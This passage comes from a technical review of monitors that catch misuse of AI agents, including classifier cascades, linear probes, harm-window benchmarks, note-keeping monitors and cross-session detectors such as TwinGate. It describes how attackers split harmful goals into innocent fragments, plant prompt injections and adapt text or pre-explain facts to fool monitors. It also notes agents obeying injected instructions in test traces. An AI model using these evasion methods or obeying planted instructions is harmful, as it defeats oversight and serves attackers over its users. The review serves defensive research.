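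The rate per query fell by about half, but two vulnerabilities are very few to base a rate on. If the two systems were equally weak and each discovery were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by luck about a quarter of the time. Later tests strengthen the case. Across all three of Anthropic's systems that use exchange classifiers, red-teamers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Luck alone would produce a difference this large from the old pair less than one time in 20. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

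### Cascades and probes

To reduce computing, Anthropic arranged its classifiers in a *cascade*, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because the larger one checks them. In the first version, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the larger one used about 30% as much computing as the small one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced the computing needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

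Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in this two-stage version, none of which worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the reward programme did find strategies that worked on all of them, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid red-teamers' failure to find one is therefore weak evidence about what a well-resourced attacker could do.

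The final version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model already computes the activations, scoring them adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example for Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

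Probes that judge text as it appears are trained on examples with one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one. Split tasks pose the same difficulty. A probe trained in the simplest way would learn to give the shared opening an intermediate harm score. Anthropic instead gives most weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can give an innocent opening a low score and raise it only when later text changes the meaning. Anthropic also averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't cause an alarm.

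In the production version, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combines both. The two make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
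| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The system uses roughly 40 times less compute than the plain exchange classifier. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. That rate is slightly higher than those of the two preceding versions but much lower than the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025.

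The rate can be this low partly because the subject is narrow and few people ask an assistant about anything close to nerve agents. Biologists and chemists probably run into the filter more often than the average suggests, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A monitor for office agents can't rely on a rare subject, because the payroll clerk's leak involves salaries, a summary and an email, which are all common in office work.

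### When does a conversation become harmful?

A monitor also has to catch an agent's misuse before the damage is done, but most tests score a late flag the same as an early one. The Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues scores timing separately. It contains about 6,200 traces and covers split tasks and prompt injection.

The split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a human-checked dataset of harmful agent tasks, each divided into three to 13 harmless-looking requests. The dataset contains only the user's messages, so the Oxford researchers had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies. For prompt injection, they took recorded runs from the benchmark AgentDojo, cut them off where the agent reads the planted instruction, and had Gemma continue them. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of the resulting traces, and ignores it and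 finishes the user's task in 947.

Besides a monitor's view, cadence and score, the benchmark defines a *harm window*, which has three markers:

- *E*, the evidence onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- *O*, the goal onset, is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- *O*<sub>exec</sub> is the first tool call at or after *O*, which normally carries out the goal.

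The window runs from *E* to *O*<sub>exec</sub>, and a detection counts only if the monitor's first flag falls inside it. The best monitor is the one that detects the largest share of harmful traces this way while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

In one trace of 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, a user who wants to steal a fictional company's financial data mixes harmless requests with harmful ones.

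| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts a deceptive email to staff | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it (*E*) | In the window |
| 44 | Saves the passwords that staff sent back | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to sending the data to an outsider (*O*) | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data (*O*<sub>exec</sub>) | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

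This window is 44 messages long. The median is 10 for split tasks and 2 for injections, where the agent usually reads the instruction, announces what it will do and does it. The scoring gives equal credit for a flag anywhere in the window, which gives late flags too much credit in long cases. A flag at message 67 would protect the financial data, but by then the attacker has had the passwords for more than 20 messages.

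### Judging the content or the action

The researchers compared four monitor designs. One reads only the agent's current message. Two read the whole conversation so far, but one of these rates the combined purpose of the tasks in it (the content), while the other rates only what the agent is doing now (the action). In the fourth, extract-and-evaluate, one model call picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation, and a second call judges the agent from those quotations and the user's first message. The results below are for monitors that run on Gemma 4.

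| Monitor | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | First flag in window, split tasks | AUC, injection | First flag in window, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole conversation, content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

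A monitor that rates the action does almost as well on split tasks as one that rates the content, and far better on injections. The content monitor does little better than chance on injections because every injection trace contains the planted instruction, even when the agent ignores it. It gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless traces, so no threshold could bring its false alarm rate under 10%.

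Framing also mattered in a comparison of two other monitors with nearly identical prompts. When the researchers added the agent's messages and asked about its latest action, the AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6, a model from Alibaba.

The content monitor's failure depends partly on what counts as harmless. A security team may well want to know that someone has planted an instruction in a company inbox, even if the agent ignored it, and for that purpose the monitor's flags would be correct. But if a flag stops the agent, anyone who can send an email could halt its work. Like the Oxford benchmark, *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safety rules for agents, doesn't label a trace unsafe for containing a malicious request or instruction that the agent refuses, ignores or safely handles.

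Ordinary guard models also did worse on injections than on split tasks. Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of 0.91 on split tasks and 0.80 on injections, and Qwen3Guard reached 0.90 and 0.63. These guards sort text into categories such as violence or fraud, and none of their categories describes an agent obeying someone other than its user. Giving Llama Guard a list of categories written for the benchmark helped slightly on split tasks but not on injections.

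The action monitor's advantage also depends on which model it uses. With versions of Qwen3.5, its AUC on injections fell from 0.98 for the largest model to 0.81 for the smallest, which still scored 0.90 on split tasks. A company that picks a cheap monitor after testing it only on split tasks could therefore be badly exposed to injections.

### Early flags

The best monitor in the table placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the split tasks, although it flagged 93% of them at some point. Nearly all the other first flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document, which the labelling rules deliberately place before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably a little late, and one had no good reason.

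So an early flag on a harmful trace is usually a sign that the monitor detected something real. For a team that investigates flags instead of blocking the agent automatically, an early flag may be better than one inside the window because it leaves more time. But a reviewer who opens the trace at message 14 finds one unsent email and may reasonably let it pass.

The content monitor's figure is only 17% because it scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and often flags a harmful request one message before the agent agrees to it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its figure rose to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%. The choice between a content monitor and an action monitor therefore affects timing much less than the raw results suggest.

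The figures also somewhat overstate the performance of all the monitors. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the test results, picking the one that put the most first flags in the window. A real deployment would have to set its thresholds in advance. When the researchers did this using a small separate set of harmless traces, extract-and-evaluate fell from 50% to 38% and the action monitor from 43% to 21%. Recall hardly changed, but the monitors flagged more of the harmful traces early.

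### Why refused requests still raise flags

An agent sometimes recognises a split task and refuses to continue. To test how monitors handle this, Pramod and colleagues made three copies of each of 548 harmful traces and ended each copy with a refusal at a different point. In one copy, the agent refuses where it would have committed to its first harmful act, so it does nothing that the benchmark counts as harmful.

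The content monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of these copies with nearly every model tested. It usually scored the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10. This makes sense because the monitor is instructed to judge the purpose of the tasks so far, and a refusal made because the tasks look like fraud supports the conclusion that they are.

Action monitors almost never flagged the refusal itself, but with most models they still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies. Those flags came before the refusal, during the same preparatory steps that caused the early flags on the harmful traces. When a monitor reads messages in order, its verdict at message 14 can't take into account a refusal at message 25.

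Calling all these flags false positives is debatable, because a user did ask for something harmful. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that such requests are grounds for suspicion, but they object that the agent was about to stop the task anyway, and that reviewing each flag takes time that could go to an attack in progress. This is a good reason to keep such flags out of the urgent queue but a weaker reason to discard them, because a person whom the agent has just refused may try again in a new conversation.

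### What synthetic traces can't establish

One model wrote all the agent's messages and invented all the tools' replies in the split-task traces. Real tools return errors, irrelevant files and far more text, any of which could distract a monitor. Claude Opus 5 labelled where the harm window of each split task begins. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same traces, the two models picked the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful traces.

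The Oxford traces of split tasks may have been too easy to flag, which is a more specific reason to doubt the scores. A monitor that read only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90, which should be hard if every step looks harmless. In DecompBench, guard models labelled about 97% of single fragments harmless. The monitors in the two tests read different things, which may explain part of the gap, but Gemma's instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told Gemma the attacker's goal so that it would interpret each request as intended, and Gemma sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for the decisive step.

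They checked whether this leak affected the results. When they rewrote 50 traces without telling Gemma the goal, the content monitor flagged 40 instead of 42. But in 34 of those 40, the first flag was on a user message, and the user messages were identical in both versions. A second check, which hid the agent's commentary, also used the content monitor. Neither check is much evidence about monitors that rate the agent's actions.

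The 10% cap on false alarms is another limit. When the three main Gemma monitors were each tested on the two kinds of attack with a 2% cap, five of the six pairings had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave too many harmless traces the top score. Anthropic's classifiers refuse 0.05% of traffic. Their job is far narrower, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it gives some idea of how much a general monitor would have to improve before a large provider could let it block agents automatically.

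### Keeping notes instead of rereading

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every step needs a lot of compute in long runs and can miss an early clue among later messages. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, a monitor that keeps short notes instead. Before each tool call, one part of the monitor updates the notes with anything relevant to security from the latest step. The notes, which the agent never sees, record what the user wants, any warning signs and any resemblance to known attacks. Another part, the judge, reads only the notes and the proposed call, then approves or rejects the call.

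In one test case, the user has an agent find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to him. The case resembles the payroll leak but takes place in one conversation. ShadowMem recorded after the first step that the document was confidential, and after the second that the contact worked for a possible competitor. It approved both steps and then rejected the email.

A small open model, Qwen3-4B, learns both jobs by trial and error. The judge gets a reward for each correct decision. The note-taker gets a reward if the current decision is correct and smaller ones if later decisions are, because a detail that seems unimportant now may matter several steps later. Notes longer than 2,500 characters are penalized.

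Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on harmful tasks that an automated attacker had split into chains of ordinary tool calls. All the attacks succeed against an unguarded agent.

| Monitor on Qwen3-4B | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the full trace, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Judge reads the full trace, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
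| Judge reads notes, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Judge reads notes, both parts trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version in the third row stopped every attack because it rejected everything, so monitors shouldn't be judged only by the attacks they stop. Training made the largest difference, and the notes seem to have helped further. But the test included only 18 harmless tasks, the ones left over from training, and the attack percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 24, which suggests there were 24 attacks. The notes' advantage over the trained judge with the full trace may therefore be a difference of only two attacks and three harmless tasks.

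ShadowMem did even better against prompt injection. An attack that plants instructions at several points in a run succeeded more than 90% of the time against three unprotected agents and never against agents with ShadowMem. With ShadowMem, the agents completed 73% of their harmless tasks, compared with about 75% without protection. The record of what the user wants was especially important here. Without it, the average success rate of five kinds of injection rose from 0.7% to 7.5% for one agent, presumably because the judge had nothing to compare the agent's actions with.

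The researchers also gave an attacker access to ShadowMem's notes and its reasons for each rejection. When a strong AI model rewrote the requests, 25% of the split tasks succeeded, but still none of the injections did. In the successful case they describe, the attacker gave an innocent explanation in advance for each fact the notes would record. Nothing in the conversation contradicted these explanations, so the monitor accepted them. Attackers in the Cisco Talos logs got similar results from false claims of permission, without access to any monitor's notes. No monitor that reads only the conversation can check such a claim. Injections are easier to resist because the notes contain the user's real request, which the attacker can't change.

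### Guards for individual tool calls

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that keeps no notes. Before each tool call, the model reads the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, all earlier actions and their results, and the proposed call. It gives separate answers on whether the context contains a source of risk and whether the agent's behaviour is unsafe. If an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, the model can answer yes to the first and no to the second, which is more useful to a security team than a single score.

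The guard's training data resemble the "benign confounders" of the Hateful Memes dataset. Each set of examples begins with a run that turns unsafe at a known step. A program keeps everything before that step and writes two other continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. The earlier history is identical in all three runs, so the guard can't use it to tell them apart. Each set also includes a harmless task that uses the same tools, so the guard can't just learn that sending email is dangerous.

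After initial training on such examples, the guard blocked too many safe actions. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was currently judging less accurately. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds was 8 points with this method, compared with 13 with standard training.

StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy on two benchmarks of single steps, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. It scored 95.7% on one benchmark but 73.8% on the other, where Llama Guard 3, an ordinary text guard, scored 82.2%. When StepGuard guarded a working agent on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell by a relative 77.3%, and the agent's task completion rate fell by 2.8 percentage points. AgentDojo's attacks are prompt injections, so these results are better evidence about planted instructions than about users who split their own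 tasks.

Other guards learn from complete runs. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels each run as a whole because the safety of an action can depend on which files the agent opened earlier and what it later sends over the network. This is a good reason for an investigator to read the whole run, but a guard that has to approve a tool call can't wait for later network traffic. *PASTABench* (2026) raises the same objection to guards that judge a run only after it ends.

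Guards that judge finished runs well don't judge single steps as well. *AgentDoG* (2026) introduced a guard for judging whole runs. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, one version of it correctly judged about 74.1% of completed runs but only 52.5% of single steps. A company that uses such a guard to approve tool calls should test it on unfinished runs.

### Does more context always help?

Monitors usually detect split tasks better when given more of the conversation. In the Oxford tests, the content monitor given the full conversation beat the monitor given only the current message on all nine models that ran both, by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUC. Mixing harmless requests into the conversation lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points with Gemma. This dilution was much milder than in the earlier calculation, partly because the average harmful trace grew only from 30 messages to 42.

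Some monitors do worse on longer traces. *The Oversight Gap* gave seven monitors both of the traces they needed, along with the rule for comparing them, and lengthened the traces from 2 turns to 64. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short traces did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short traces predicted this. Performance on long sessions therefore has to be measured for each model, since an average over models would not describe any of them accurately.

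Keeping notes avoids accumulating text, but the notes can leave out important details. When Wang and colleagues doubled the penalty for long notes, the success rate of split tasks rose from 8.3% to 20.8%. A note-taker also has to choose what to record before the run ends, which is a particular problem for fragments that mean nothing until a later one arrives, like the first half of the XOR example.

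*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. One model condenses the trace into 16 lists of numbers, and a second reads these alongside the original text, so the summary can guide its attention without replacing the evidence. On LongSafety, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, TRACE's safety rate fell only from 79% to 76% as the context grew, while that of MAGE, a monitor that keeps a shadow memory, fell from 78% to 55%. Part of this advantage may come from TRACE condensing the complete trace at once, which lets it use the ending to decide which early details mattered. MAGE updates its memory as the run unfolds. A monitor that has to stop an agent midway can't use the ending either.

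Longer reasoning does not make up for the lack of a better view or a better question. In the Oxford tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3.6 produce 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered its AUC on split tasks with all four prompts tested. Gemma's AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04, but it produced 49 to 80 times as much text on the three prompts with recorded counts. Asking the monitor about action instead of content improved the results on injections far more and took almost no extra compute.

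All these tests are short compared with real agent work. ShadowMem's longest attack had 24 turns, and the longest traces in *The Oversight Gap* had 64. In the Talos logs, one operator had an agent take more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. At that length, a monitor that rereads everything may be too expensive to run at every step, and nobody has shown that a monitor that keeps notes would still have the information it needs.

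## Tests of monitors that link separate conversations

Even a monitor that judged single conversations perfectly would miss the payroll clerk, because each of the clerk's three sessions looks like office work. To connect them, a monitor must store information between sessions and have a way to decide which sessions belong together. Researchers have tried grouping requests by user account, by the agent that received them, by the files and addresses they mention, and by similarity of purpose. Grouping by purpose works even when an attacker uses several accounts, but it can group unrelated users who have similar interests.

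### Keeping each user's most suspicious prompts

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a small memory for each user. They created hard tasks with a process called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, in which a language model rewrites existing multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong, compliant models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates met these criteria, and the main tests used 50 biology questions.

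Splitting the questions raised attackers' accuracy a lot on the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. When a small open model split the questions into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, accuracy rose to 50.6%. The small model alone did little better than guessing, and the best conventional jailbreak of GPT-5 reached 18.7%. Splitting mattered less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly.

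The detection tests counted fragments of these questions as harmful, and fragments of older questions on similar subjects, which leading models do not refuse, as harmless. The two sets are fairly hard to tell apart because the harmless fragments are also about hazardous subjects. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of only 0.60 on single fragments, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

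The researchers then had the trained guard score every prompt and kept each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts in a buffer. When the user sends a new prompt, a language model reads the buffered prompts from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system denies the user's further requests.

The buffer raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the reader, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the much larger Llama 3 70B. A memory therefore helps most when the model reading it can work out how the prompts fit together.

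A simpler design that keeps only a user's latest prompts works well when about half of them are harmful, but fails when harmless filler pushes the harmful fragments out. The buffer handles filler better because it selects prompts by score instead of date, though filler still lowered its precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

The guard's AUC of 0.76 helps explain why. Among 400 harmless prompts of the kind in the test, about 96 on average would outscore a randomly chosen fragment, and the buffer holds only 30 items. The highest-scoring fragments would still get in, but many others would not. Harmless items cause trouble here by filling the buffer, rather than by adding noise to a sum as they did in the pooled-score example.

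### A session judge, a full log and a short memory

CSTM-Bench, the benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, groups messages by the agent that receives them. Each scenario contains the messages sent to one kind of agent, such as a customer-support assistant, over a series of sessions. A short policy sets out what the agent may do. The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, 14 plainly harmless ones, and 14 hard harmless ones that resemble attacks. In some of the hard harmless scenarios, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request for one more. In others, agents working in parallel receive matching halves of an instruction. All of these requests stay within the agent's policy.

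The benchmark compares three monitors that run on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A session judge reads each session separately and flags the scenario if it flags any session. A full-log monitor reads every incoming message in chronological order. A memory monitor reads only the messages that a lightweight filter has added to a ranked memory with 50 slots.

A language model sets up the filter by writing examples of messages that comply with the agent's policy. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, is then used to measure how far each new message lies from these examples. A message enters the memory if it lies farther out than 90% of the examples, and the most unusual messages rank highest. If the memory overflows, the filter merges similar entries.

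The benchmark also has a second version of the attacks, with the text adapted to get past the session judge.

| Monitor | Attacks caught, original text (of 26) | Attacks caught, adapted text (of 26) | False alarms, plainly harmless (of 14) | False alarms, hard harmless (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory of 50 items | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

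The session judge's perfect score on the original text shows that every attack there had at least one session that looked suspicious by itself. The original set therefore tests whether a monitor can still notice such a session among harmless ones. But the session judge also raised false alarms on nearly two thirds of the hard harmless scenarios.

The full-log monitor did worse than the short memory, which the paper attributes to dilution. A few odd messages among dozens of routine ones look like normal variation in a busy workplace, and the model has to give one verdict on the whole log. The filter removes much of the routine work first. Lack of space was not the cause, since the full-log monitor's longest prompt filled 14.8% of the model's context window and nothing was cut off.

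The results for individual scenarios support this explanation. On the adapted text, the session judge missed 12 attacks, the ones that require a monitor to connect sessions. The full-log monitor caught five of these and the memory monitor caught six. Of the 14 attacks that the session judge still caught, the full-log monitor caught eight and the memory monitor caught 13. Nearly all of the memory monitor's advantage came from attacks that could be detected from a single session. The filter kept the incriminating session in view, but there is little evidence that it made the model better at connecting innocent-looking pieces.

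The 50-place memory also never filled up. No attack scenario has more than 40 messages, so the filter could leave out ordinary messages but never had to discard or merge any it had admitted. A real agent might receive that many messages in an hour. The test can't show whether the memory would still hold an early fragment after weeks of traffic, when a short memory would be most useful.

The numbers are also small. On the adapted text, the memory monitor caught seven attacks that the full-log monitor missed, and missed one that the full-log monitor caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The memory monitor also had its own instructions, written to suit a ranked list, and the paper does not establish how much of the improvement came from them. The adapted text targeted the session judge, and an attacker who targeted the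 filter might reduce the memory's score of 19 considerably.

The benchmark's only author, Ari Azarafrooz, works at Intrinsec AI, which has published a plugin with a similar memory. Azarafrooz acknowledges the test's limits, describing every figure as directional, and has released the data but not the code. Azarafrooz also tested a commercial version of the memory but withheld the results.

### Connecting events in a graph

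In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) looked for connections between tool actions instead of messages. They recreated 24 cyber campaigns from public reports, including GTG-1002, and split each into 4 to 16 fragments. Agents carried out the fragments in separate sessions inside an isolated test environment, which recorded every tool call and result.

The detector turns these records into a graph in which each point is an event, either a call or a result. It connects each call to its result and connects events in the same session. It also connects events that mention the same file path, web address or host, and events whose tool inputs are nearly identical. Each group of connected events forms a chain. A classifier scores each event, and a chain receives the score of its most suspicious event.

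Only the links for shared resources and similar inputs can connect events in different sessions. The graph records which user caused each event but does not link events just because the same user caused them. In the payroll case, it could connect Monday to Tuesday because the path of the saved salary file appears in both sessions, even if the clerk had changed accounts.

Four classifiers designed for graphs reached F1 scores between 0.936 and 0.956. Three ordinary classifiers, which received a summary of each event's neighbours but not the whole graph, scored between 0.878 and 0.905. The best graph classifier beat the best ordinary one by about 0.05. Most of the links are within a session, so it is unclear how much connecting sessions contributed to either result.

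The harmless data may have made the task easier. The harmful records came from agents using real tools in the test environment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmless ones, inventing the tool calls, file contents and error messages. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to tell invented records from real ones.

The classifiers had enough information to do this, since their inputs included the size of each request and response in bytes, the event's position in its session and whether the call succeeded. Claude's instructions specified target sizes for tool results and called for errors in roughly 30% of the fragments, while real tools follow no such targets. In an early version, each harmless chain had only one session, which made the two kinds of data almost trivial to separate. The researchers then matched the lengths more closely, though a bug left too many chains with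 eight sessions. They acknowledge that the two sets may still differ in ways they did not measure.

The five-point advantage of the graph classifiers doesn't settle whether they recognise attacks, because invented records could also differ from real ones in how often they reuse file names. Running harmless tasks through the same test environment would be a much better check, but the researchers judged it too expensive. Until someone does this, the F1 scores are weak evidence that the detector recognises attacks. MSSBench had a similar flaw, and a rule based on image size beat most of the models.

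The scores for individual campaigns better show how the detector would perform when attacks are rare. The researchers compared each campaign's events with all the harmless test events, and the best classifier's F1 ranged from 0.814 for the most heavily represented campaigns to 0.063 for the smallest. It wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless events throughout, so for the smallest campaign only about one flag in 30 was right, however many of its events the classifier caught. The overall F1 of 0.956 is much higher because roughly half of all the test events came from attacks. The test attacks also probably resembled those in the training data, since the researchers divided the data by sample and not by campaign, so the classifiers could train on other versions of the same 24 campaigns.

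### Matching requests without knowing who sent them

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider has no reliable information about who sends a request. The provider sees a single stream of requests, with the fragments of an attack mixed in among other users' questions. Their system therefore has to detect from the text alone that two requests serve the same harmful goal.

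Linking fragments of one goal is difficult because they can be about quite different subjects. An ordinary embedding model places texts on similar topics close together, so it would put a question about salary tables far from one about email attachments. Sun and colleagues trained an embedding model to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together. Training pulls each fragment towards the complete goal, which also brings the fragments closer to one another. It uses harmless requests only to push the harmful groups away from them. Performance fell sharply when the researchers either pulled related harmless requests together as well or left out the complete goals.

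TwinGate also has a second, untrained embedding model that represents a request's literal meaning. It handles each new request in the following order:

1. If the request is nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, it searches all the stored requests for one that the trained model places very close to the new one. If it finds one, it blocks the request.
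3. If it finds no match, it allows the request.

It then stores the request and the decision for future comparisons.

The first fragment of a new attack normally passes because there is nothing to match it against. When TwinGate stopped an attack, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring two matching requests before a block lowered the share of attacks caught from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

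In the main test, TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of the harmful tasks, with a false-positive rate below 0.002. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. Attackers who knew exactly how TwinGate worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. On one server with four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, well above the average of about 116 a second for traffic of 10 million requests a day.

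TwinGate's data are better matched than FragBench's in one respect, because the same three language models split both the harmful and the harmless tasks, so writing style should not reveal which is which. The subjects still differ, because the harmful goals come from safety benchmarks and the harmless tasks from general collections of instructions. TwinGate may therefore rely partly on recognising dangerous topics.

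The false-positive rate could also rise on a larger service. TwinGate blocks a request that is close enough to any stored request, so each stored request adds another chance of an accidental match. The test set, about a tenth of a collection of 3.62 million requests, was far smaller than the number a large provider receives in a day. Sun and colleagues tested search speed with millions of stored requests but did not report false positives at that scale.

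Storage limits how far back TwinGate can search. One processor holds about 6 million requests, or a little over 14 hours of traffic at 10 million a day. By merging similar requests, TwinGate worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, which would extend the history to about two and a half days. That is still much shorter than an attack like the missile project in Yemen, which can go on for months. More processors would extend the history further but reduce privacy somewhat.

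### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a large provider receives 10 million requests a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.002, a monitor would wrongly flag up to 20,000 of them. If 100 of the day's requests belong to attacks and the monitor catches 76, the provider has 20,076 flags, of which 76, or about one in 264, are correct.

TwinGate's 76% is the share of tasks in which it blocked at least one request, so using it this way is generous. It could block a smaller share of individual attack requests, particularly because the first one in a task usually passes. If it caught 40 of the 100 attack requests, about one flag in 500 would be correct.

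The result depends most on how common attacks are, and no company has published that figure. With 10,000 attack requests among the 10 million, more than a quarter of the flags would be right. With only 100, the monitor could raise no more than 76 false flags a day for at least half of its flags to be right. That would require a false-positive rate of about one in 130,000, more than 250 times lower than 0.002.

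Whether 20,000 false flags are tolerable depends on how the provider handles them. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the provider would need about 200 full-time reviewers. If the system simply blocked the requests, as TwinGate does, many users would ask something else. But TwinGate copies its earlier decision whenever a nearly identical request arrives, so one wrong block on a popular question could affect everyone who asks it. The test data contained no repeated requests, so the published rate doesn't show how often this would happen.

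### Escalating in stages

A provider can treat the first flag as a reason to look more closely. Suppose a slower and better monitor reads the 20,076 flagged requests together with the earlier requests they matched. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 68 correct and 200 false flags remain. About one in four of the remaining flags is then correct, and three reviewers could handle the work.

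These figures assume that the second monitor can recognize the first one's false flags. That may be difficult, because a harmless request that one model wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another. If the second monitor kept 10% of the false flags, 2,000 would remain and only one flag in 30 would be correct. A second stage also can't catch attacks that the first one missed, but it can indirectly reduce their number if it lets the provider set a lower threshold for the first stage, as in Anthropic's cascade for single conversations.

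Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested escalation across accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then clusters the request with others of similar meaning, whoever sent them. It compares the request only with each cluster's centre, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. The system keeps a list of each cluster's most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.

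The system calls a second model if the new request is very suspicious or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold. That model reads the suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. Several moderately suspicious requests from different accounts can together trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. The system added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

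The researchers hid split cyberattacks in harmless traffic from programming agents and web chats. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the system caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that read each conversation alone caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

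The measured effect of dilution is milder than the pooled-score example would suggest, probably because clustering keeps most of the unrelated traffic out of the comparison. But even the more diluted test is far from the conditions of a large service, where harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. A typical stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a rate of 1.47%, the system refused something in about 400 of the harmless conversations. Even if it had also refused something in all 272 harmful ones, only about 40% of the affected conversations would have been harmful.

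The 1.47% rate is per conversation, whereas TwinGate's 0.2% is per request. If errors were independent, TwinGate's rate would add up to about 1.4% over a conversation of seven requests.

With more sensitive settings, the system caught 85% of the attacks in the more diluted stream, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The standard monitor had a false-positive rate of 9% when it caught as many. By one measure of the slowest detections, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before the system caught them, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68% of the attacks.

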